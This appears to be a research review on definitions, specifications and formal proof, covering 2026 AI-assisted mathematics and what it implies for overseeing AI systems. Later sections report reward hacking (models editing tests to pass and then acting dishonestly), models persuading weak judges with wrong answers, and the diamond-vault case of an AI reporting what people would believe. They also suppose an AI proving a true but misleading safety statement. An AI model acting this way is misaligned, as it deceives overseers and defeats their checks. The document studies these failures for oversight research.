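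Goldwasser and Micali also gave a method that meets the definition, encrypting one binary digit at a time. In a toy version with 77 = 7 × 11 as part of the public key, the sender encrypts 0 by picking a random number that shares no factor with 77, squaring it, and taking the remainder after division by 77. To encrypt 1, the sender also multiplies the square by 6 before taking the remainder. The recipient, who knows the factor 7, divides the encrypted number by 7. A remainder of 1, 2 or 4 means 0, and a remainder of 3, 5 or 6 means 1. For example, 25 leaves a remainder of 4, so it is an encryption of 0. When a number hundreds of digits long replaces 77, the proof of security assumes only that nobody can efficiently tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 without knowing the factors.

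But anyone can multiply an encrypted number by 6. Multiplying 25 by 6 gives 150, which leaves a remainder of 73 when divided by 77. When the recipient divides 73 by 7, the remainder is 3, so the 0 has become a 1. A stranger can therefore reverse an encrypted vote without being able to read it. If the stranger can also get the recipient to decrypt the altered number and reveal the result, the stranger learns the original vote too.

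This is a chosen-ciphertext attack (a ciphertext is an encrypted message). It doesn't contradict Goldwasser and Micali's proof, because the attacker in their game can't get anything decrypted. In practice attackers sometimes can, and in 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that such an attack could work against a different encryption method. Some web servers' error messages revealed whether a decrypted message had the right format, so an attacker could recover a secret message by sending about a million altered ciphertexts and watching the errors.

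Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon had already proposed a stronger definition in 1991. It uses the same game but lets the attacker have any ciphertext decrypted except the one from the referee. Goldwasser and Micali's method fails under this definition because the attacker can multiply the referee's ciphertext by 6 and ask for the product to be decrypted.

Semantic security is too permissive for many purposes, but the stronger definition can be too strict. Suppose a program adds a meaningless digit to the end of every ciphertext, and the recipient ignores it. An attacker could change that digit, have the altered ciphertext decrypted, and win the game, although the extra digit harms nobody. The stronger definition also rules out some useful methods because it forbids computing with ciphertexts without decrypting them. Multiplying two of Goldwasser and Micali's encrypted digits gives an encryption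 of the digits' sum, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Related methods let election officials add up encrypted votes without opening any of them.

Cryptographers use several definitions of security and choose among them based on what an attacker might be able to do. A proof can show that a method meets a definition, but not that the definition covers every attack that matters.

The choice of definition has mattered a great deal in cryptography. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) argues that definitions changed the field more than new algorithms, proofs or technologies did. The blog post *Psst—It's The Definition* attributes Goldwasser and Micali's award mainly to their definition of security, while acknowledging that the definition "needed some work". *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (Rogaway, 2012) says that people invent definitions rather than find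 them in nature.

### Definitions as creative work

The philosopher Fenner Tanswell takes a similar view of mathematics. According to *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026), he treats mathematical concepts as things that people engineer, refining, reorganizing or replacing them as their needs change. On this view, choosing a definition is often a substantial contribution in itself, but mathematicians and computer scientists don't always reward it as one. *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* (2010) calls it unimaginable that a leading conference in theoretical computer science would accept a paper containing only a new definition, but suggests that perhaps one should.

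*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) draws on two mathematicians to argue that correctness alone doesn't make a proof valuable. Yuri Manin held that the precision of mathematics lies first in its definitions and second in its proofs. In his experience, the hardest part of checking a proof was usually working out what the author meant, because the definitions were inadequate or missing. William Thurston thought that the real product of mathematics is human understanding. He compared mathematicians to people new to computers who print the first 10,000 primes and then realise they didn't want a list.

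Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that a theorem about structures unconnected to the rest of mathematics has little value, however rigorous its proof. The theorems about gentle functions would be an example. They also report a partial reply from Jeremy Avigad, a logician who defends the importance of formal proof. He agrees that mathematicians value understanding and that some computer-generated proofs provide little of it, but suggests that formal proofs may offer a different kind.

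Hadari and Koberda report that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the code proved the standard statement. This gave mathematicians good grounds for accepting the theorem, but explaining why the argument works is a separate task. Humans had also stated the theorem themselves, in the nineteenth century, using concepts that humans had invented.

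### Traces that a machine could score

Fruitful definitions have effects that a program can count. They shorten proofs, are reused often, and connect fields that had seemed unrelated. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) argues for such measures. It treats mathematics as a vast network of statements and suggests that the important ones may stand out by their position in it, for example because many proofs pass through them.

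One of their candidate scores, from earlier work on program libraries, is the amount of text that a definition saves:

score = length of the library before − length of the definition − length of the library after.

Suppose a library contains the phrase "n is greater than 1 and only 1 and n divide it" 1,000 times, for a total of 12,000 words. Replacing it with "n is prime" leaves 3,000 words, and the definition itself takes 16, so the score is 8,984. If the phrase occurred only once, the score would be 12 − 3 − 16 = −7, and the definition wouldn't be worth having.

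When definitions build on other definitions, the savings in length multiply. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in Mathlib in October 2025 had about 600 lines, but would grow to about 10¹⁰⁴ if written out in Lean's most basic terms. No person or machine could work with mathematics in that form, which is strong evidence that shortening proofs is a large part of what good definitions do.

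Good definitions do more than save text, however. The stronger definition of secure encryption is longer than that of semantic security, and proving that a method meets it usually takes more work. Cryptographers adopted it because it excludes real attacks, a benefit that a word count wouldn't measure. The score also depends on the library. The definition of "gentle" would save a lot of text in a library full of theorems about gentle functions.

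Reuse is hard to measure too. *DreamProver* (2026), which describes a system that builds a library of lemmas, cites an analysis of an earlier system, LEGO-Prover. The analysis found no clear evidence that LEGO-Prover effectively used its growing library, or that the library improved its results for the same amount of computing.

The most careful test of such scores so far concerns theorems, not definitions. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) measures how well various scores predict which Mathlib theorems mathematicians single out by marking them as main results, putting them on lists of important theorems, or naming them. The table shows how often each score ranks a singled-out theorem above another theorem from the same field, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

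| Score | Main results | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the proof relative to the statement | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| Later use in other proofs | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| All features available once someone has proved the theorem | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Rating by a language model that sees the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Those features and the language model's rating combined | 81% | 87% | 84% |

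No single feature did as well as the combination, and adding information about later use didn't improve on what was visible from the start. An AI system could therefore be guided without waiting years to find out whether a result was interesting. Gangloff found that one set of weights worked almost as well as separate weights for each way of singling out theorems, so mathematicians' tastes seem to have a lot in common.

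But the scores predict what mathematicians already value, and Gangloff notes that people may agree because they have learned to value the same things. A score can also be easier to raise than the quality it stands for. A model rewarded for long proofs of short statements could raise its score by writing worse proofs. Barkeshli and colleagues avoid this by using the length of the shortest possible proof, but no program can find that length in general. They acknowledge that how to reward an AI system for creating abstractions "is still an open research problem".

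### Systems that form concepts

Programs have invented mathematical concepts since the 1970s, when AM explored elementary mathematics using 243 hand-written rules of thumb. A newer system, FERMAT, starts with a few definitions and combines them. For example, from "x times z equals y" it can get "there is some z for which x times z equals y", which means x divides y. Most combinations are dull, so Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write short programs that score how interesting each concept is. They kept the programs that led to the most discoveries and had the model improve them.

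A discovery counted if it matched one of 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook. Starting from basic arithmetic, FERMAT found 4.4 of these per one-minute run when it chose its steps at random, and 8.6 with the best hand-written score, which favours concepts that take few steps to build. With the best programs from the language model, it found about 24, including prime numbers. But the best program still gave equality too high a score, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

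This test gives one point for anything in the textbook and zero for everything else, so a new concept as good as the prime number would score zero.

*Twitch* (2026) describes a system with a more practical aim, which is to help an automatic prover solve hard problems. It looks for reusable patterns in easier proofs or in failed attempts at a hard problem. When it learns from a failed attempt, it concentrates on simple statements that needed long proofs. This gives the patterns a clear purpose, but somebody still chooses the problems.

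Aggarwal and colleagues returned to Euler's polyhedra. They gave their system data on surfaces made of triangles, some shaped like a sphere and some like a ring. One part of the system proposed conjectures based on numbers the system could compute, and it earned its largest reward when a prover could prove one. Another part tried to keep it from earning that reward by changing which surfaces it could see. The researchers wanted to know whether the system would come up with the number of leftover loops, which nobody had given it.

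It found the number in 5.7% of its statements. Without the reward for provable statements, the share was 3.2%, and a version that only looked for patterns in the data never found the number. This supports Lakatos's view that attempts at proof help produce good concepts. But the researchers had already turned each surface into a table that gives the number by a single subtraction, and they acknowledge that seeing surfaces in this way was a historic breakthrough.

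They also gave the data to language models and asked for a mathematically interesting formula. An answer counted as a success if it identified the numbers as descriptions of surfaces and mentioned homology. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 12 of 60 attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra in none. With a strong hint about "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in all ten attempts and Astra in one. But one of Astra's answers was a compact formula that was true of every surface in the data, which a proof checker could have confirmed. It counted as a failure because the researchers were looking for a different concept, one they already knew. They explain that they chose a known concept because it can be very hard to recognise an interesting new one.

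There is no agreed test for new concepts. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write that finding the right definitions and conjectures is at least as important as proving the conjectures. But their benchmark tests only proofs, because in June 2026 they had no "concrete proposals" for measuring whether AI systems can produce useful definitions.

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest tracking how much people use a concept after an AI system discovers it. That would be better evidence than a match with a textbook, but it could take decades to collect and would still depend on what people wanted the concept for. The stronger definition of secure encryption, for example, would suit someone who protects private messages but not someone who has to add up encrypted votes.

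## What happens when the work goes beyond what people can state?

An AI system can prove a theorem using concepts no person has learned and an argument no person follows. People can still trust the result if they understand the statement, because a proof checker can confirm the proof. This happened several times in 2026, with questions mathematicians had been asking for decades.

### Old questions, new answers

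The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it. The first map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it.

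In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions he had found with Claude Fable 5. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes it as a map of degree 7 with a constant determinant that sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. It disproves the conjecture in dimensions three and above. The two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, is still open.

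In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. The surface of an ordinary ball has one. You can cover it with two flat maps that label each point with a complex number, and the rule for switching between them is z → 1/z. A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere would be similar, but with three complex numbers for each point. In August Alpöge posted a 108-page construction of one, which an internal version of Claude produced under his direction. Boris Alexeev then formalized the proof in Lean.

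The third result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. In September OpenAI released a proof that this can happen when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that there now seems to be little doubt about the result, but they find the prose proof "mostly incomprehensible".

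*Formal Conjectures* reports that formal proofs confirmed all three results, using statements already in its library. Each question can be stated in a sentence or two of ordinary mathematics. Contributors wrote the Lean versions before anyone had an answer, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit a proof. OpenAI changed only technical details of the library's Navier–Stokes statement, such as imports and notation.

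A statement written in advance can still be wrong, as the library's audit showed, and it may not be entirely human work. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most recent submissions use AI tools. A person still reviews each submission.

The Navier–Stokes result also shows that people can disagree about a question they posed themselves. Charles Fefferman's official statement of this Millennium Prize Problem asks for a proof of any one of four alternatives. Two say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, and two say that some flow breaks down, possibly under a force. OpenAI proved the last two. But Liu says that the forced version was expected to be much easier than the unforced one and is less interesting. On that view, the official statement was too permissive for people who wanted to know how a fluid behaves with no outside force. Liu also reports a dispute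 over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down without a force.

### How much a person has to read

In September 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on one line. AI agents had written the proof in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled its 13.4 million lines and that it passed Comparator.

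Even that line can be misstated. In a later post on Xena, Buzzard gives a version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little damage, since nobody could prove the false statement.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, also has a formal proof. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. In Mathlib, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Mathlib excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere.

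Alpöge released his and Claude's 17-million-line proof with a four-page note. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities say that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

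Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the independent kernel nanoda accepted the roughly 1.5 million declarations behind the theorems. Rubinstein is also writing a readable account with the help of AI models. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove.

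On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft by hand. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

The matrix-multiplication exponent takes more care to state. In November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4 and formalized the proof in Lean. This means that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, compared with about n^2.81 for Strassen's method. It also means that no method can do substantially better, but to trust this, a reader has to check which methods the definition covers. If it covered only methods that add and multiply, for example, the exponent would be 3, which Strassen's method beats by also using subtraction.

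The classification of finite simple groups needs far more definitions. A group is a collection of transformations that you can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state the theorem in one sentence in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Apart from 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups, every finite simple group is alternating, of Lie type, or cyclic with a prime number of elements. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

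That one sentence relies on many definitions, because each sporadic group needs its own. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, scattered among more than 250,000 lines that the statement's file imports. An expert who read 100 lines an hour would need 56 hours to read the essential ones. That is not much time for such a large theorem, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

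| Result | Lines of Lean | What a person has to read | Who had checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Navier–Stokes blowup | About 230,000 | A statement in Formal Conjectures | The library's reviewers |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | One line about whole numbers | Buzzard, using Comparator |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | A short condition and the definition of the zeta function | Experts in Lean and number theory |
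| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines of definitions | Nobody Buzzard had met by 12 November |

Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly. It is good evidence against some errors. Suppose the definition of M11, the smallest sporadic group, described some other group by mistake. The real M11 would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a definition that is too broad makes the theorem easier to prove. If "of Lie type" were loose enough to include a simple group that nobody had discovered, the proof would still work and the list would look complete.

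People also have to check that the formal statement matches the claimed result. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for about 290 theorems, and Buzzard estimates that in 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw only "with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

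### When the AI system asks the question

In all these cases, people had asked the question first, using terms whose meaning they had largely settled. An AI system that works more independently could also choose the questions.

The work has already moved slightly in that direction. In *A Sum Formula for Finite Subspaces in Function Fields*, Granville (2026) studies how high the degrees of polynomials that add up to zero can be, given how many different roots they have. For three such polynomials with no root in common, the highest degree is at most the number of different roots minus 1. The polynomials t², 1 − t² and −1 reach this limit, because their highest degree is 2 and they have three different roots between them, 0, 1 and −1.

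An earlier version of Granville's paper had a weaker bound for larger sets of polynomials. Researchers at Axiom asked AxiomProver to check one of his proofs in Lean. The system also sharpened the bound for four polynomials on its own, by counting some roots less heavily. Granville could see at once that this was an improvement, because the new bound answered his question in almost the same terms.

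A theorem on a subject that nobody has thought about would be harder to judge. The question would be whether anyone should care about it, rather than whether its statement is faithful, because nobody had an intention for the statement to match. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* leaves such questions of taste and value to mathematicians. It quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who points out that Lean will certify even a fact as trivial as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

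An AI system that chooses what to prove can choose statements that suit it. Suppose someone asks it to show that its code is safe, and it proves that the code never divides by zero. That statement is short, true and easy to read, but it doesn't show that the code is safe, because the code could still send the user's passwords to a stranger.

### A tower of invented definitions

AI systems can invent any number of definitions inside a proof. The kernel checks every use of them, and readers can ignore them if the final statement doesn't depend on them. Definitions that the statement does depend on are a problem, because readers can't know what has been proved until they read them.

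A formal definition is an abbreviation, so in principle you can always replace it with what it stands for, which logicians call unfolding. Leonid Fel's conjecture is a small example with definitions made by people. By adding 3s and 5s, you can make every positive whole number except 1, 2, 4 and 7, which are called gaps. Fel attached a series of numbers K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on to any set of numbers made this way, using an idea from advanced algebra called syzygies. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) report in *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* that AxiomProver wrote both a Lean statement of the conjecture and its proof, working from an ordinary-language version that included all the definitions.

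For two starting numbers a and b with no common factor, the definition of K₀ works out to ab/2. The first case of the conjecture says

K₀ = number of gaps + (a + b − 1)/2.

Writing ab/2 in place of K₀ and rearranging gives

number of gaps = (a − 1)(b − 1)/2.

The remaining formula no longer contains K₀ or syzygies, and a schoolchild can test it. For 3 and 5, it gives 2 × 4/2 = 4 gaps, which is correct. James Joseph Sylvester knew this formula in the nineteenth century.

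Unfolding is rarely this simple. In a tower of 31 definitions where each one after the first uses the one below it twice, the top definition written out in full contains the bottom one 2³⁰ times, more than a billion. Reading each definition once, from the bottom up, takes much less work, and Buzzard's count of 5,600 lines is based on reading this way. The reader then has to understand each definition well enough to use it in the next, and a misunderstanding near the bottom affects everything above it.

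The other way to avoid an invented definition is to ask for a consequence in familiar terms. Suppose an AI system calls a program "tame", explains the word in 200 new definitions, and proves that its program is tame. The user only wants to know that the program never changes files outside its own folder. If the system also proves that no tame program changes files outside its own folder, the user can read that one sentence and skip the 200 definitions. But somebody has to think of asking for this, the system has to find another proof, and the user won't learn what else "tame" guarantees without asking for that too.

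Sometimes nothing is lost. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about sums of divisors. For a whole number n, let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n, the divisors of n add up to at most

H + e^H · log H.

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.32. Someone who didn't trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could ask for a Lean proof of this inequality instead. But a mathematician had to find the equivalence, and a new concept may not have one.

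People can also test a definition by proving consequences of it, without replacing it. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves that each is simple and how many elements it has. The 15 don't include the Monster, the largest sporadic group. Anyone can compare the sizes with published tables, which list 7,920 elements for M11. Size doesn't always identify a simple group, though. Two of the infinite families contain different groups of the same size, and Höhn tells them apart by counting classes of elements that are their own inverses.

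Both kinds of check are easier when there is a human-written text to compare against. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of some 16 million lines based on an algebraic geometry reference work of about 7,500 pages. Permanent tags link each Lean declaration to the text mathematicians already use. A definition that an AI system invents has no such text, except one the system writes itself.

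### The diamond in the vault

For some properties, people can't write a checkable statement at all. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described one such case, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

Their example is a vault with a diamond inside. An AI system controls the vault's doors, locks and other machinery, which are too complicated for people to follow. It can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the owners choose the actions whose predicted video looks best. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera, the video still looks perfect. The AI system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, since it needs to understand the theft to predict the video, but the owners see only the picture.

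The obvious specification, "the camera shows the diamond at the end", is too permissive because it accepts the screen. The owners could add a scale or a second camera, but a clever thief could fool those as well. They could also train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" using cases where they know the answer. But two quite different ways of answering fit those cases equally well:

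- Report whether the diamond is there.
- Report whether a person who watched the video would believe it is there.

The two give different answers only when the video fools people, and in those cases the owners can't supply the right answer for training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many training methods, and for each they described a way the system might still learn to report what people would believe.

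Formal proofs face the same difficulty. We could define a diamond reasonably well as carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, but a verifier receives only symbols, so a proof about the vault has to start from a mathematical model of the vault. If that model leaves out screens, the proof can be valid even though the diamond is gone. Fonseca and colleagues found the same kind of gap in verified systems whose proofs assumed a more reliable network than the real one.

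Other properties are hard to define as well as observe. Someone who wants to know whether an AI adviser is manipulating them can't easily say where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Their own opinion isn't a reliable test, because successful manipulation would change it.

### Can people ask for enough?

One view is that human statements will be enough, because people care about consequences and can usually say which ones. Passengers don't need to understand an aircraft's control software to want it to keep the plane level. If an AI system's new concept has effects that matter to people, they can state those effects in their own words and ask for a proof. If it has none, they have little reason to worry about its definition. People also learn new concepts. The zeta function was once unfamiliar, and today experts can agree on a formal definition of it.

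The results of 2026 support this view, at least in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far more complex than its statement, but checking that the code proves the right statement took only about a day. Much of this could apply to software, where the program and its inputs are also exact objects that a statement can refer to directly.

On the opposite view, the properties that matter most will be among those that people can't state. In Wentworth's refrigerator example, a list of easy conditions leaves out flaws that the buyer hasn't thought of. A more capable system makes this problem worse because it can find more ways to satisfy the list without providing what the buyer wanted. The most dangerous failures may also look like success, as the theft of the diamond does.

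The mathematical successes are weak evidence against this second view. Mathematicians had picked those problems partly because they could state them clearly, so the successes are little guide to work that nobody knows how to state. Mathematical objects also have nothing like a hidden screen. Once people agree on what a complex structure is, the six-sphere either has one or doesn't, and the statement is about the sphere itself rather than a camera's image of it.

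People can often state limits more easily than goals. The owners of the vault can't define everything that would count as keeping the diamond safe, but they could ask for a proof that the control program never opens the outer door at night. That would rule out one way of stealing the diamond, though they would still have to go into the vault from time to time to check that it's there.

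## What follows for oversight that relies on checkable outputs?

People who supervise AI systems can write down requirements in advance, judge results later, or do both. This table compares the main plans by who decides what counts as correct and when they decide it.

| Strategy | Who says what counts as correct | When | What can go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-proving models | Whoever writes the verifier | Before training, for each kind of task | The answer meets a faulty specification |
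| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Developers, in the program that grades answers | Before training, for each kind of task | The model learns to pass the grader without doing the task |
| Verified software | Programmers, in a formal specification | Before the proof, for each program | The specification leaves out something the customer needs |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Experts and the people affected, in a model of the world and a safety specification | Before the system acts, for each setting | Something happens that the model leaves out |
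| Debate | A judge | After two AI systems have argued, case by case | The wrong side persuades the judge |
| Learned verifiers | People who label examples | Before the verifier's training | An answer is wrong in a way the examples don't cover |

Debate and learned verifiers give a weaker guarantee, but they don't need a hand-written specification, so people can use them on tasks that nobody knows how to define exactly.

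### Rewards from a checker

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count verifiable rewards among the main reasons for recent progress in AI, but warn that these rewards get harder to design as tasks broaden. In slightly misconfigured programming environments, models have learned to edit the tests to always pass. Some of those models then behaved dishonestly in work unrelated to programming.

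In this kind of training, the grading program is the specification, and it rewards the model for any gap the model finds. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a language model on rewards from a fixed, imperfect verifier. The rewards rose while the model's correctness fell, until a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports experiments in which two permissive verifiers with quite different faults both did damage, so the problem wasn't limited to one mistake. Outside such experiments, developers rarely see the reward diverge from the truth, because anyone who had an exact verifier would train on it.

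*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends feeding the verifier unusual answers before training to look for gaps. This can expose a verifier that treats a program's printed output as evidence that the program works. It helps less with a requirement that nobody thought of, because somebody has to recognise that the accepted answer is wrong.

Another remedy is to reward proofs instead of test results. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then running a safety programme at the British research agency, argues that such rewards are much harder to cheat because a proof has to cover every case, not just the tested ones. Proofs remove the gaps between tests but don't fix any gaps in the specification.

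### Verified software

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal software proofs routine. The main obstacle has been the work they require. In 2009 the operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day's work for every line of code. Kleppmann argues that if AI writes the proofs, programmers will no longer need to read AI-generated code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

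He adds that the difficulty will then move to writing the specification, which he calls "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. The comparison is fair for the few people who wrote such proofs. Most programmers never did, so a formal specification is extra work for them, however easy the proof becomes.

The part of his prediction about proofs is holding up well, at least for short programs like those in DafnyBench. Claude Opus 4.7 could write and prove nearly all of the programs in that benchmark.

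### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend this idea from programs to their effects on the world. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI system's surroundings respond to what it does.
- A safety specification states a property that the system must have.
- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

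For an AI system that controls a power grid, the world model might predict the load on each line, and the specification might set a limit on that load. The verifier would block any action that could break the limit. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance of overload below one in a million.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it guaranteed nothing about the landing. Dickson cites a historical failure rate of about 50% for Mars missions and an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only to about 40%.

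Dickson also doubts that anyone can build good enough models of the dangers that matter most. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of a real body to start from. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs much sooner than with modelling and specification. Even a valid proof about a machine wouldn't show that a particular physical machine is the one described in the proof.

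*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be inexact as long as it errs on the safe side. A model that bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature or having complete data about the starting conditions. For a virus, one could check whether any of its proteins would let it enter a human cell, instead of simulating the whole body. This test is deliberately too strict and would also block some useful gene therapies.

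That is a good answer when the strict condition covers every route to harm, so somebody has to list the kinds of harm first. A virus that destroys crops, for example, would pass even this cautious test because it never has to enter a human cell.

The reply adds two safeguards. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup controller when they diverge, and cryptography can tie a proof to a particular machine. The reply recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because conversation is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe.

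Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the approach hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. The reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and this one makes them explicit so that people can inspect them. That makes mistakes easier to find, but only for readers who know the subject well enough to recognize them.

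ARIA has since narrowed its plans. In November 2025 it dropped a planned track of specialised machine learning because general models were improving faster than expected. Nora Ammann, who took over as programme director, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved from that track to tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026 she thought countries were less likely to agree in time to let powerful AI act only through such a verifier. The programme now starts with cybersecurity. It also funds better ways to write and inspect specifications because, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

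### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and look for flaws in each other's arguments. A person or a weaker AI system then decides which one is right. Nobody has to define a good answer in advance, because the judge only has to recognise one in a particular case.

Li and colleagues describe a version with a proven guarantee. Suppose Alice, an AI system, defends a claim about statistics, and everyone agrees that the claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Her opponent, Bob, picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of finding one she is wrong about. The debate then moves to that paper, and Alice has to defend her claim about it by breaking the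 claim into smaller ones.

If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, one false paper would overturn the claim, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of picking that paper. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument depends too much on individual pieces of evidence.

After three rounds like the one with 66 papers, Bob has at least about a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom, which the judge then rules on. Repeating the debate roughly 290 times would raise his chance of reaching one at least once to 99%. Judging every claim at the bottom would take 99³, or 970,299, decisions.

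But this guarantee assumes the judge is an oracle, whose answers define what is correct. The theorem doesn't cover a judge whose rulings vary from day to day or can be swayed by rhetoric. A specification applies the same rule to every answer, and people can inspect it before any answer arrives. Debate still needs some specification, since the parties must agree how smaller claims settle a larger one. For example, they might agree that a claim is true if most published papers support it, which would be a poor specification in many fields. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgment as a black box.

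Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to convince the judge with wrong answers, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. Debate, which added a critic, raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the judge alone.

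The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it won almost every case by writing at length, which the judge mistook for quality.

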